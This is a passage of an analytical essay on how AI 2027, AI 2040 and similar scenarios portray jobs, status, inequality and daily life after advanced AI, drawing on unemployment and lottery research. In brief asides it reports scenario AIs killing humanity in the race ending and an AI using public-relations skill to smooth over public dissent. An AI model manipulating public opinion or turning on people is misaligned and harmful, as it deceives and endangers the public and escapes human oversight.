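A couple in their forties with a ten-year-old daughter and an 80-year-old grandfather would have enough money, a safe city and excellent advice from their phones. But we can't tell where the daughter would go on a Monday morning. Schools exist partly to prepare children for work, which she will probably never have to do. Her school might close, carry on from habit, or become much better because every child has a superintelligent tutor. The only teaching in the branch is in April 2028, when AIs tutor OpenBrain's technical staff, who are falling hopelessly behind.

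The grandfather's health matters just as much, and would affect the family more than a flying car. If the cures for many diseases include some of the diseases of old age, he may live decades longer, and the family has to plan for a very different future. If they don't, he may die just before a cure arrives, in a world where everyone expects one.

The 2030 chapter is even further from ordinary life. People settle the solar system, and the AIs reflect on the meaning of existence. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the new age as "unimaginably amazing in almost every way but more familiar in some". They give no example of what stays familiar, which would probably cover most of the table's missing entries.

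### Why is there so little?

Kokotajlo and colleagues give one reason in another note to the 2029 chapter. They don't mean the chapter to show the long-run state of the world, which they say will probably change much more dramatically by 2035 or so. For the long run, they refer readers to *Deep Utopia*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

Kokotajlo's remark that social change is hard to predict could be a second reason, although he wasn't defending the length of any text. The AI Futures Project makes a similar admission on AI 2040's front page, comparing predicting the effects of its policies to working out how best to fight World War 3, with even less precedent.

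A third reason, inferred but strongly supported by the text, is that AI 2027 is about who controls the AIs and whether the United States and China go to war. It follows the Oversight Committee, the negotiators and the AIs from month to month, while ordinary people appear mainly as voters, workers and poll numbers. The team's tabletop exercises probably encouraged this, because a war game needs players for governments and companies but has no obvious role for ordinary people. The team could also extend existing trends in computing power and benchmark scores, but no similar trend exists for what people do when machines can do everything.

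The difficulty of predicting daily life is a weak excuse on its own for saying little about it, because AI 2027 gives precise details about things that are just as hard to predict. The Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain's net approval rating is around minus 20 percent in March 2028, and the Vice President leads by five points in September. Readers understand that these numbers are there to make the story definite. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, even though this meant depicting only one of many possible futures. They could have depicted one possible family in the same way.

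Kokotajlo's own argument about the speed of human thought also suggests that daily life in the near future should be easier to forecast than the technology. A year after superintelligence arrives, nearly everyone has the same parents, children and religion as before. A daughter who was eight in 2027 is ten in 2029, and somebody still has to look after her. How her parents will feel after a year or two without work is hard to predict, and that would have been a good reason to sketch several possibilities.

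The note about the long run is a fair warning against treating 2029 as humanity's final condition, but the years before 2035 still matter. Six years is a third of the daughter's childhood and possibly the rest of the grandfather's life. The note also weakens the case for optimism. The team expects the long run to be very good for most people, but it describes only a period it expects to be temporary, so readers have almost no basis for judging that expectation.

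The focus on control is a much better reason for saying little about daily life, at least in AI 2027. In the race ending, people have wonderful lives in 2029 but are dead in 2030, so a forecaster with limited space should explain why the AIs do or don't turn on humanity before describing details such as schools. Kokotajlo and colleagues also never presented the slowdown ending as one people should want.

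With AI 2040, the AI Futures Project is asking people to want the result. It says the point of the scenario was to be detailed and comprehensive, and to work things out step by step without relying on abstractions like doom or utopia. "Everybody feels incredibly wealthy" is still fairly abstract. A parent deciding whether to support Plan A could reasonably ask what her children would do all day in 2036, and "hard to predict" is an honest answer but not a very reassuring one. If the social upheaval could turn out well or badly depending on policy, the policies that would make it turn out well belong in the plan as much as the rules for inspecting data centres.

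## How do other scenarios portray life in comfort?

Other writers have written more about ordinary life than AI 2027 and AI 2040 do, and most of them are less cheerful about it. The fullest account is *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, which the blogger L Rudolf L published in three parts and then as a single piece on 17 February 2025, about six weeks before AI 2027 came out.

### Sham jobs and robot licences

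In *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, researchers learn to control the goals of AIs in time, so they never turn on people. The ending is still bleak, although by the late 2030s doctors can cure every disease and Americans' life expectancy is rising by more than a year every year.

An office worker around 2030 goes to the office, attends a team meeting, checks the AIs' progress, has a ritual conversation with the boss, and approves a few AI decisions that a law or contract requires a human to approve. This takes a few hours. Workers spend the rest of the day on office chat and scrolling on their phones, and many feel quietly guilty about it. Individual competence no longer matters, so offices become cosier, more viciously political, or both.

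Firms keep these people because the firms were already profitable and are now more so, because nobody can easily tell which employees have essential knowledge, and because companies that fire large numbers of people attract online mobs. But firms don't hire anyone new, even to replace people who retire, so the sham jobs go to people who already had real ones, and young people have a much harder time finding a first job.

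In L Rudolf L's scenario, a full basic income still looks expensive in 2031 and 2032 because the American economy is growing at only 5 percent a year. In AI 2027, growth speeds up about thirtyfold, so the government can afford to be generous. A reader commenting under L Rudolf L's scenario complained that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. He replied that the AIs keep getting smarter, but that by then almost everything is limited by experiments, factories, land and permits rather than by intelligence. If the reader is right, the sham office might last only a year or two before governments could afford to pay people to stay at home, but if L Rudolf L is right, it could last for much of someone's career.

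In L Rudolf L's scenario, robots arrive in large numbers from 2033, and by 2035 many households in rich countries have one that does nearly all the manual work at home. American voters dislike being retrained for ceremonial desk jobs, so politicians pass the PROSPER Act, which bars robot makers from selling household services directly. Instead, local people use government loans to buy robots and get a licence to operate in one territory, usually with 30,000 to 150,000 residents. For example, Joe Smith of Prescott, Arizona, buys ten plumbing robots. The robots do the plumbing and an AI does the planning and accounts. Joe does very little, but he is officially a small-business owner rather than a welfare recipient.

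The scheme goes wrong in a believable way. One owner's robots are much like another's, so open competition would drive profits to zero. Licence holders therefore do whatever they can to stop local authorities from licensing newcomers, and those who started with the most money and the best connections usually win. Soon a few families in each area control nearly everything that produces an income, and marrying into one of them becomes a common way to get ahead. Many other people give up on earning anything and move to places where property is extremely cheap.

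By 2036 practically everyone in the EU lives on some kind of state payment. The payments come through a patronage network rather than a single system, and the network is so complicated that no human could understand it without an AI. The average person just about gets by, and has to take part in elaborate cultural rites and bureaucratic routines in return. China's leaders hold living standards at around $37,000 a head for a while to pay for more robots. Later they promise that there will always be at least a billion Han Chinese, living in families and free to have children, with about the standard of living that $40,000 a year would buy in a rich country in 2025. The Party keeps permanent control of culture and national strategy. One reader thought a promise of this kind was worth asking for in democracies too, and would be easier to get now than later.

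In replies to readers, L Rudolf L says that leaders make such promises to people they no longer need mostly because of their self-image. American leaders think of themselves as lovers of freedom, and Chinese leaders as heirs to a civilisation. People's comfort therefore depends on what their rulers would be ashamed to do. In the scenario's North Korea, the rulers feel no such shame, so they let a large part of the population starve and they sterilise the rest.

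In the mid-2030s it is almost impossible to get ahead through effort, so many ambitious people turn to virtual-reality games that simulate achievement. Some young men move to countries too poor for police drones and become criminals. Some young women try to get ahead by socialising with the rich, which often means sex work. The biggest change in social life comes earlier, around 2029, when AI makes charisma easy to produce. Anyone can create an attractive, eloquent AI guru and pose as its humble assistant. For less than a thousand dollars, a commune can have its own apps, news and encyclopaedia that leave out all the inconvenient facts. Hundreds of thousands of movements form, mostly local, with dozens to thousands of members each. Many members agree to constant surveillance because the AI recommends it. AI 2027 mentions in passing that some people turn to religion, and this scenario gives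 a plausible account of how that might happen and who might profit from it. The same tools also help fitness clubs, bands and fan forums, which are mostly harmless.

In this scenario, the world's factories produce more than a thousand times as much in 2040 as in 2025. Most of this output goes to geopolitical competition, rivalry among the elite and the AIs' own projects, which have little to do with people. Governments treat spending on humans much as they treat foreign aid today, and would find it hard to put more than 1 percent of their resources into it. But 1 percent would be plenty, since 1 percent of output is more than ten times everything the world's factories made in 2025. Nearly all Americans are reasonably well off by 2040, and the billions of people who are still poor look likely to be comfortable within a few years. The scenario is therefore on course for a benign ending, though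 it hasn't clearly reached one by 2040.

L Rudolf L clearly doesn't think this outcome is good. In the scenario's last paragraph, most of humanity stands powerless while machines consume the stars. Every AI does what its owner tells it, but people no longer understand or influence what the machines are doing, which is a bigger worry than the welfare budget.

### Provided for, amused and dwindling

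Three writers answered AI 2027's call for alternative timelines with what they call a "medium" scenario, published on 1 June 2025. In it, AI has large effects but never becomes superintelligent, because anything much cleverer than a bright human turns out to need an impractical amount of computing power. The writers wanted to describe a plausible future in enough detail for people to see the dangers, rather than predict exactly what will happen.

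In February 2029 the United States introduces a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, with more for families with children. Nayebi also used $1,000 a month in his calculations. The government raises some of the money through taxes on companies and capital gains, with generous exemptions for AI companies, and prints the rest.

In the medium scenario, ordinary Americans live reasonably comfortable lives by 2035. A third of them are nominally employed, and perhaps a fifth of those do anything that resembles real work. That comes to about 7 percent, close to the 8 percent who still have jobs in Kokotajlo's description of Plan A. Most of the others spend the day on their phones, whereas Kokotajlo expects a ferment of new ideologies and political fights.

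They spend it on OpenConnection, which begins as a social network filled with AI-made videos. Later it adds AI avatars, which people treat as friends and then as boyfriends and girlfriends. By the summer of 2027, 46 percent of people aged 25 to 30 have no close human friends. By 2035, only about a third of parents put serious effort into raising their children, and the rest leave all of it to a rented robot. The fertility rate is close to 0.1 children per woman.

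A small group of company owners and politicians runs the country. They keep people comfortable because it costs them very little and because enough of the group would object to letting most of humanity die. The scenario describes it as extraordinary luck that nothing worse happened, but it presents the ending as a loss because humanity stops attempting anything difficult and never reaches the stars.

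One reader found the decline hard to believe, arguing that with a basic income and robot nannies, any group that decided to have children, for religious reasons or because large families had become fashionable, would grow exponentially. Another pointed out that many people today don't have children because they lack the time or money, and this scenario gives them both. Someone replying in the same discussion conceded that humanity wouldn't die out, but put the chance of a population crash far worse than current forecasts at about 70 percent if the rest of the scenario came true.

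Some arithmetic supports the first reader. At a fertility rate of 0.1, each generation is about a twentieth the size of the one before. Suppose that 1 percent of women have six children each. They account for 0.06 of the 0.1, or 60 percent of all babies. If those children also have six each, the group triples every generation and is as large as the whole original population after between four and five generations, or a little over a century, so the population would crash only temporarily.

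This assumes that the children stay. If two thirds of them leave for OpenConnection and have no children, the group stops growing. The argument therefore depends on whether a community can keep a third of its teenagers away from the most addictive entertainment ever made. The fertility figure is only possible if hardly any can. Even if every other woman had no children, women with six could make up at most 1 in 60 of the total. Nearly every religious and traditional community in the country would have to give in to the app within about eight years of the first avatars, which seems much too fast. A fertility rate of 0.5 would have been almost as alarming and much easier to believe.

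### The same robots with different owners

Marshall Brain's 2003 novel *Manna*, subtitled "Two Views of Humanity's Future", is much older than the other texts and more hopeful about one of the two automated societies it portrays. The societies have much the same robots and differ mainly in who owns the machines.

In America, robots have concentrated wealth so heavily that the country warehouses millions of unemployed people as prisoners in what is called the terrafoam system. Two visitors, Cynthia and Linda, tell the narrator that he is seeing the worst that robots have to offer, a society in which robots control humans instead of the reverse. They come from the Australia Project, where everyone owns a share of the machines.

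The case for universal basic capital rests on the difference between owning a share of the robots and depending on the people who own them. A man in terrafoam is an expense to the robots' owners. When the robots improve, it gets cheaper to feed and guard him, but nobody has a reason to give him more. In Australia he would own part of the same robots, so any improvement would make him richer. He wouldn't have to rely on anyone's generosity or, as in *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, on his rulers' sense of shame.

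But L Rudolf L's robot licences are also meant to make ordinary people owners, and a few families still end up owning nearly everything. The PROSPER Act issues a limited number of licences, and well-connected people collect them. Giving everyone an equal share avoids that at the start, but the shares would also have to be hard to lose, because people who are short of money will sell them to richer people if they can.

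*The Australia Project* (2006), a blog post that reproduces part of the novel, describes how Eric Renson, an American from the open-source software movement, founded the project. He first tries to fight the arrival of robots and realises that he can't. He then adds robots to the open-source model, in which anyone may use and copy a program for free. This is the weakest part of the idea, because copying a program costs almost nothing, while every robot needs metal, energy and space. An open design for a plumbing robot is no use to someone who has no land, materials or machine to build it with, so somebody has to pay for the first ones. The novel dates the project to 2012, but nothing like it happened then or since.

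Manna is also the only one of these texts in which a character narrates his own life. In chapter eight, the narrator wakes from an operation to fit an implant called Vertebrane and asks whether the doctors have done anything, because he feels exactly the same. Linda sits nearby with her eyes closed, and he can't tell whether she is reading her email or walking around in a virtual world. She explains that the implant starts in "pass-through mode", which leaves his senses unchanged, and that he will need a day or two to learn to use it.

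Brain clearly means Australia to be the good society. But if the implant has a mode that leaves his senses alone, it has others that don't, and he ought to know who can switch between them. Owning a share doesn't settle that. Company is also odd in this world, because Linda has kindly stayed at his bedside while he sleeps, yet her mind may have been elsewhere the whole time.

### A good ending without very capable AI

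The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a European think tank that wants policymakers to test their plans against several futures. CFG's *The future of AI* contains five scenarios with two endings each. At least one of the ten endings, "A bright winter", is favourable and has recognisable people in it. It belongs to the scenario in which AI progress stalls.

By 2029 in that ending, tens of millions of people use AI assistants for coding and research, and tens of millions more have digital companions. Where the law allows it, doctors use AI for diagnosis and learn to check its recommendations. Writers and artists use AI tools but aren't replaced by them. Scheduling assistants have built-in safeguards against double-booking. Free, open models keep prices low, and change is slow enough for most people to adapt. Nobody needs a citizen's dividend, presumably because nearly everyone still has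 a job.

CFG presents all this as good news, but the bright winter isn't a benign ending in the sense used for AI 2027 and AI 2040, because it has no very capable AI. People keep their work and their influence because AI isn't capable enough to replace them. Which of the scenario's two endings happens depends on one enormous training run, on which a leading company bets everything. If the run disappoints, the result is the bright winter. If it succeeds, rivals soon copy the breakthrough, hackers remove the safeguards from an open version, and small businesses spend 2028 under constant attack. The bright winter also requires progress to stall in 2026 and 2027, which it shows no sign of doing.

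CFG is more wary of futures where AI does become very useful. In its "Big AI" scenario, machines plan, write and chat with people like friends while a few companies take control of the market. People disagree about whether this is progress or a loss of agency. In "The agent economy", one of the scenario's two endings, tireless digital workers could bring growth and leave human labour behind.

### What does a person's day add?

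These writers had to decide things that AI 2027 leaves open. Joe Smith has a name and a town, so he needs a way to explain his income to his neighbours without embarrassment. The office worker needs something to do after the morning meeting. Parents in the medium scenario either bring up their children or hand them to a robot. AI 2027 includes a "generous" basic income but doesn't describe how anyone feels about collecting it.

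Scenarios still give life in comfort limited space. In the audio version of *A History of the Future, 2025-2040*, the chapter called "The human condition in the 2030s" lasts 97 seconds, after more than 19 minutes on the robot economy. Most of the scenario's material on daily life is in other chapters, including about 14 minutes on culture and cults and about 14 on the end of office work.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, required entrants in its 2022 worldbuilding contest to imagine a good world in 2045 and write day-in-the-life stories set in it. The story requirement kept entrants from describing the future entirely in terms of treaties and growth rates. But the contest asked for hopeful worlds, so the pleasant days in its entries are not evidence that such worlds are likely.

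Every added detail makes a story less probable. Robot licences that a few families capture are less likely than robot licences of some kind, which are less likely than some scheme to give people an income. Readers tend to feel the opposite, because a man with ten plumbing robots is easier to picture than an income scheme. The texts also contradict one another in equally vivid detail. In L Rudolf L's scenario, people join local cults that keep them off the open internet, while in the medium scenario nearly everyone ends up on one app. These can't both be typical of the same country in the same decade.

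Some of the details have implications that can be checked. One is the fertility rate of 0.1, which is hard to believe. The robot licences are more plausible. If the robots are identical and the number of permits is limited, it is reasonable to expect the holders to keep newcomers out, and anyone who disagrees can say which step is wrong. For instance, a government could auction the licences every year, which would make it harder for the families to hold on to them. The personalised pop song that narrates someone's drive home from the grocery store, also from L Rudolf L's scenario, only helps a reader picture the scene, and nothing else in the story depends on it.

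By this standard, the sham office is probably the most credible picture of daily life in any of these texts, at least for a few years. It rests on motives managers already have, such as not wanting to fire people in a good year or lose someone who turns out to be essential. Its weak point is competition from firms with no human staff. L Rudolf L also sees this, and describes companies cutting corners on human oversight and some AI-run firms moving to countries with fewer rules.

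## What happens to work and status?

Sham office jobs last only as long as an employer will pay for them. In AI 2027 and AI 2040, most jobs disappear within a few years of machines learning to do them.

### Jobs in the two endings

In the slowdown ending by Kokotajlo and colleagues, demand for human workers rises shortly before it collapses. In May 2028, new robots could take some jobs, but there aren't enough and the Pentagon gets them first. Factories therefore recruit people to work in shifts around the clock, while AIs watch them through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each piece of equipment. A laid-off accountant could presumably do this work without experience, though she might be building the robots that will replace her. By October, people are losing their jobs and are "happy to be replaced".

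This is easy to believe of someone who has spent the summer following a camera's instructions and is offered a generous government income to stop, but harder to believe of a surgeon or a carpenter who loves the work. In March, much of the public was still anxious about losing jobs to AI, so the change of mood takes seven months. The AI also uses its skill at public relations to smooth over a lot of possible dissent in 2029, so it may have caused some of the happiness.

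The scenario gives no examples or numbers for the makeshift government jobs of 2029. A proposal from Anthropic could make such jobs useful. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, the company suggests public investment in human-facing work if unemployment ever exceeds its historical peaks, so that people who want a job can have one. A government could pay for an extra adult in every classroom, or for people to visit the elderly.

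In AI 2040, 8 percent of Americans are still in paid work by 2036–37. In the highlights that Rodriguez and Cox published from their interview, nobody explains who these people are. Eight percent would be about 21 million people if it means today's adults, or about 27 million if it means the whole population. For comparison, federal, state and local governments now employ roughly 23 million. About 60 percent of Americans over 16 currently have a job, so around seven in every eight jobs would be gone.

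Robots could do that much work. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes the scenario's 2032 limit of 80 million robots in America, with permits costing around $200,000 each. A robot that works day and night at human speed works as many hours as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks, so 80 million could do about twice the work of the present American workforce. If a permit lasts five years, it costs an employer about $9,500 a year for each worker replaced, which is less than a full-time minimum wage. If employers have to buy a new permit every year, the cost per worker rises to about $48,000, and a human cleaner could compete for a while longer.

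The reviewer expects a large labour shock in 2031 if governments don't regulate, and thinks a limit on robots in 2032 would come a bit late. Most mainstream forecasts are far milder. Windfall Trust cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI will temporarily displace just over 9 percent of American workers over a ten-year transition.

The 8 percent employment rate may reflect what people want to do as much as what employers need. With a dividend of around $1 million a year, a nurse who earned $80,000 would raise her income by less than a tenth by going to work. Some people would do it anyway because they like nursing. So the low employment rate doesn't prove that nobody would hire the other 92 percent.

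### Jobs that last because buyers want a human

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, told Fortune (2026) that spending and employment will move towards what he calls the "relational sector" as AI makes everything else cheap. In these jobs, people are paying partly for the human element. Someone may want a particular barista, a live singer, or a priest who has also lost a parent. Imas expects the middle class to start spending as the wealthy do today.

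His evidence includes experiments showing that people will pay more for a product if some others can't buy it. In follow-up work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium for exclusivity fell dramatically when AI had helped make the product, because people assumed that anything an AI made could be reproduced. This is good evidence that people value human work differently, but it measures the pleasure of owning something that others can't have. That is a different motive from wanting human company, and it would support far fewer jobs, because a potter who sells exclusivity can't take on many more customers without making the work less exclusive.

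Imas also points to today's billionaires, who can buy whatever they like. This is weaker evidence, because no billionaire has yet been able to choose between a human nanny and a robot that is better at the job.

Even in Restrepo's fully automated economy, people may keep some "supplementary" work, which growth doesn't depend on. Stand-up comedy would presumably count, unlike generating electricity. According to Windfall Trust, the economic supplement to AI 2040 similarly assumes that inherently human tasks add almost nothing to output.

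A negligible share of output can still include many jobs. If 21 million people, about as many as now live in Florida, each earned $80,000 in an economy 200 times the size of America's in 2024, their pay would total about 0.03 percent of GDP. An economist could leave a share that small out of a model.

The number of hours in a week also limits these jobs. If 8 percent of adults work 40 hours a week each, they can give every adult an average of 3.2 hours of undivided attention. That's enough for a music lesson, a haircut and a talk with a doctor. Giving everybody ten hours would take a quarter of all adults. A middle class can't have servants the way today's wealthy do, since each family with two full-time servants needs two people willing to be servants. Performers are an exception because one singer can entertain a whole stadium, but that also means the country doesn't need many singers.

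A reader commenting on an essay by Imas argues that if most people can't afford human-made goods and services, they will end up competing to provide them to the few who can, in what the reader calls a feudalistic economy of relational labour. A large dividend mostly prevents this, because nearly everyone can then afford a few hours of other people's time and nobody has to work for a living. The worry applies more to AI 2027, where the basic income is "generous" but trillionaires can outbid everyone else for the best teachers and nurses.

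The same reader suggests that charisma may become the most desirable skill. This would be hard on many people who are good at their jobs today. An excellent but shy bookkeeper, for example, would be at a disadvantage if customers were paying mainly to spend time with her.

### Penthouses and other positional goods

In AI 2027, everyone in 2029 has "enough", but penthouses in Manhattan move even further out of the average person's reach. *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), by the economist Fred Hirsch, explains why growth has this effect. More productive factories can make more shoes or televisions, but not more of what Hirsch called positional goods, whose supply is fixed or whose value depends on rank. Examples include a cottage with an empty beach and a place at the best university. Hirsch compared the competition for these goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees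 any better.

Suppose a penthouse costs $20 million and the average income is $80,000, so that it costs 250 years of average income. Then average income rises 200-fold, as in AI 2040, and the incomes of the richest rise 2,000-fold, a figure chosen only for illustration. No one builds any more penthouses, and their price follows the incomes of the people who bid for them:

| | Before | After | Change |
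|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | $80,000 | $16 million | 200-fold |
| Price of the penthouse | $20 million | $40 billion | 2,000-fold |
| Price in years of average income | 250 | 2,500 | 10-fold |

The average person can buy 200 times as much of almost everything, but the penthouse now costs them ten times as many years of income. If all incomes had risen 200-fold, the price would have stayed at 250 years of income, so the increase comes entirely from inequality.

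Most people would do worse than this average. If the richest group started with 5 percent of all income, a 2,000-fold rise would give it half. Everybody else's income would rise about 105-fold, and the penthouse would cost them 19 times as many years of income as before. The group can't have started with more than 10 percent, because its income would then end up exceeding the total.

The price might not follow top incomes so closely. Robots could build taller towers, although space beside Central Park is limited. Very rich people might also lose interest in Manhattan. Ordinary apartments there are expensive partly because they are close to well-paid jobs, and that advantage would disappear along with the jobs. Someone who now pays half her salary to live near an office could move to the coast. Hirsch also counted senior jobs as positional goods, and saw university degrees as part of the competition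 for them. Much of this competition would end once hardly anyone had a career.

Human attention would become more of a positional good than it is today. The best violin teacher in Chicago has perhaps 30 hours a week to sell, and machines can't add to them. If her richest pupils become 2,000 times richer, they could bid up her fees, and a child whose parents live on the dividend would probably have to learn from an AI. The child might mind this even though the AI may well teach better.

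### Can anyone still move up?

In AI 2027, inequality grows mainly through the stock market. People who owned the right AI investments before the boom become much richer than the rest of society. Many become billionaires, and existing billionaires become trillionaires.

Some people in the technology industry already believe they have limited time to build wealth before machines fully replace human labour. An article on CuencaHighLife describes this viral theory, which holds that those who miss out will form a "permanent underclass". The word "underclass" became popular in the 1960s as a term for factory workers left behind by automation. It's misleading for either of these endings if it suggests poverty, but the theory could be right that those who miss out will stay lower in rank.

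People without rich parents have mostly moved up by earning more than others and saving some of it. When machines do the work, most people can no longer do this, and everyone without capital gets roughly the same payment. Suppose Ben owns nothing and Ana owns AI shares worth 100 times the yearly payment. Ben spends his whole payment on the same shares every year, while Ana leaves hers alone. If the shares and the payment grow at the same rate, Ben needs 100 years to catch up with her. If the shares grow 10 percent a year faster than the payment, he never has more than a tenth of her wealth.

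A superintelligent financial adviser wouldn't help Ben much in getting ahead of Ana. Today he might do so by being a better investor, but if both have the same excellent adviser, they will probably earn about the same return.

AI 2040's dividend would narrow the gap. By Benzinga's figures, the payment grows faster than an economy that doubles every year. If Ana's shares only keep pace with such an economy, her fortune falls from 100 times the yearly payment in 2032 to 36 times in 2035. Permit auctions make it more plausible that her shares would grow no faster than the economy, because the auctions take much of the profit that would otherwise raise the value of AI shares. AI 2027 has no comparable mechanism apart from taxing or nationalising the companies, and inequality rises steeply in that scenario.

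Old fortunes also shrink when heirs divide them, lose lawsuits or get divorced, and a government could tax inheritances heavily, so families at the top would still fall. But people at the bottom could rise only through marriage, luck or fame, and diligence would not improve their chances, except perhaps of becoming famous.

### Does status come from games or from capital?

Optimists expect people to compete at other things. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Humans’ Scarcity Mindset Inhibits Our Willingness to Embrace Abundance*, an essayist predicts that competition will become one lifestyle choice among many once everybody has the basics. People could seek admiration through sport, art, games or being the best cook in the village, and they wouldn't count machines as rivals. Pessimists expect status to follow inherited capital and closeness to whoever controls the AIs. In AI 2027,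 even the richest tycoon ranks below the few people who control them.

Chess is a good test because machines surpassed people at it long ago. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a free program on a phone now plays far better than any human. People still play chess. Chess.com, the largest chess site, has more than 200 million registered members, and Magnus Carlsen is famous for being the best human player. Few people watch the championships between programs, although the standard of play is much higher. Machines have also made chess less dependent on money, since a teenager in a poor country can study with the same free program as a grandmaster.

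Some people take defeat by a machine badly. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the board game Go, lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. When he retired three years later, he explained that even the top human player now faced an unbeatable opponent. Someone who wanted to be the best at Go, and not merely the best human player, could no longer achieve that.

Human-only competition also needs policing. Online chess sites close large numbers of accounts for cheating with computers, and a poet who used AI will be harder to catch than a chess player who did. In AI 2040, according to the LessWrong review, lie detectors become reliable for both people and AIs, so the judges of a poetry prize could use one when asking the winner whether she wrote the poem herself. Without such checks, art would probably lose more prestige than sport, because spectators can watch athletes perform.

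There also aren't enough first places for everyone. If every adult belonged to five clubs or circles of 40 people each, at most one adult in eight could be the best in any of their groups. People can admire a reliable goalkeeper or a funny friend without ranking them, though. Hirsch's limit applies to each contest, and anyone can add a contest by starting a new club, but the total amount of attention is fixed, so most new contests would have tiny audiences.

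Chess supports the optimists' view of admiration. A billionaire can't buy the world title, and club players respect whoever beats them, rich or poor. Chess gives much less support to the optimists' view of scarce goods. The two players in the 2024 world championship shared a prize fund of $2.5 million, which is little more than the AI 2040 dividend for two adults in 2035. Prizes would rise as fans and sponsors got richer, so a few hundred stars might still become wealthy through talent. Other players could earn respect, but shareholders would outbid them for scarce goods such as penthouses.

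Chess is also an easy case for the optimists, because most players today have a job, a degree or a business to be proud of. Losing a game matters less to someone who is good at her work. If games and hobbies had to provide nearly all of people's status, players might take them much more seriously, and losing could hurt a lot more.

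## What is known about people who live without needing a job?

Kokotajlo and colleagues expect many people in 2029 to settle into consumerism and be "happy enough". Nobody can check this directly, because no country has paid nearly all its citizens to live without working. But researchers have studied unemployed people, lottery winners, people on experimental basic incomes, refugees and pensioners, and each group resembles the people in AI 2027 and AI 2040 in some way.

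Someone who loses her job usually loses three things at once: her pay, her role (the tasks, colleagues and timetable that came with the job), and some of her standing relative to people who still work. In both scenarios the government replaces the pay, so the most useful studies are those in which only one or two of the three change.

### Losing the job and the pay together

The best-known study of joblessness was done in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. *The Marienthal investigation* (Oeser, 1939) gives the population as 1,486 and describes the whole village as unemployed. A team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld did the fieldwork in winter 1931–32. According to the history blog Migrant Knowledge (2020), the team collected records on 478 families, life histories of 62 people, time sheets from 80 people and meal records from 40 families.

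In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel concluded that long unemployment makes people apathetic, so that they stop using even the few opportunities they still have. Loans from the village library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, although borrowing had become free and everyone had more time to read. Most of the men stopped carrying a watch, and many could account for only a few hours of their day. The women, who still had to cook, wash and look after children on less money, kept much better track of time.

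The villagers read less even though they had free time and a free library. This is a bad sign for the people in AI 2027, who have plenty of free time and a superintelligent adviser to suggest what to do with it.

But Marienthal was also very poor. In a 1932 report, Lazarsfeld recalls that the team compiled statistics on school lunches and found that what children brought depended on how recently their parents had received unemployment relief. Jahoda and colleagues also sorted families by mood. Those they called unbroken had about 34 schillings a month per adult to live on, while those they called apathetic had about 19. Hunger and worry therefore probably caused a good part of the apathy, and a generous basic income would remove that part.

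The researchers' politics are another reason for caution. Migrant Knowledge notes that many of them were socialists committed to meaningful work, and *Resiliency or Resignation* (Clavey, 2019) argues that later readers have largely overlooked the study's political origins. Someone who believes that work gives life its meaning may be quick to see an idle man as broken, though such a bias wouldn't explain the library records.

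Later research mostly finds that unemployment is bad for people. *Unemployment impairs mental health* (Paul and Moser, 2009) combined more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34 percent of unemployed people, against 16 percent of people with jobs. Some of this gap exists because people in poor mental health are more likely to lose their jobs. But studies that follow people over time find that their mental health gets worse after they lose a job and better after they find one.

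Jahoda spent much of her later career on the question of why. In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982) she listed five things that a job supplies besides pay:

- a time structure for the day, the week and the year
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a part in some purpose larger than one's own
- status and identity
- activity that somebody requires

A job supplies these whether or not the worker wants them. The laid-off accountant in AI 2027 could get most of them elsewhere. A choir would give her company and a shared purpose, and her phone could plan her week. The last item is the hardest to replace, because she can skip choir practice when she feels low, which is probably when she most needs to go.

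The psychologist David Fryer disagreed with Jahoda and thought unemployment mainly hurts people by leaving them short of money and unable to plan ahead. A reliable basic income fixes most of the problem if Fryer is right, but if Jahoda is right, people could have all the money they want and still end up like the men of Marienthal. Studies of unemployment alone can't easily settle this, because unemployed people nearly always lose their income and their role at the same time.

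### Money from a lottery

Lottery wins show what money does by itself, because they bring money without taking away anyone's job. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of a large prize but won different amounts. In 2016, 5 to 22 years after the draw, 3,362 of them answered questions about their lives. The invitation didn't mention lotteries, which made winners less likely to give the answers they thought a winner should give.

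People who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect showed no sign of wearing off, but it was small. A prize of $100,000 after tax raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, which would move an average person past about 1.5 percent of the population. If the effect stayed proportional, $1 million would move them past about 14 percent, but only eight people in the survey had won more than a million.

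Lindqvist and colleagues found smaller effects on winners' happiness and mental health, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The increase in life satisfaction seems to come largely from winners feeling better about money. The study gives a little support to the idea that people in 2029 would be "happy enough" if that means they would call their lives satisfactory, but much less if it means they would be cheerful.

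Some of the prizes were very like a basic income. One of the lotteries paid winners between $1,400 and $7,000 a month for 10 to 50 years, and 378 of these winners answered the survey. But lottery winners become richer than their neighbours. A basic income would make the neighbours richer too, so any pleasure from getting ahead would disappear.

Winners also mostly kept working. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) found that a win caused an immediate and lasting but modest drop in earnings. It estimated that a 20-year-old who gets an extra dollar of unearned income earns about 17 cents less over a lifetime, and a 60-year-old about 4 cents less. Because the people in the Swedish studies usually had a job as well as a windfall, the results are good evidence that money doesn't ruin people, but very little evidence about the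 effects of losing a job.

### Three years of basic income

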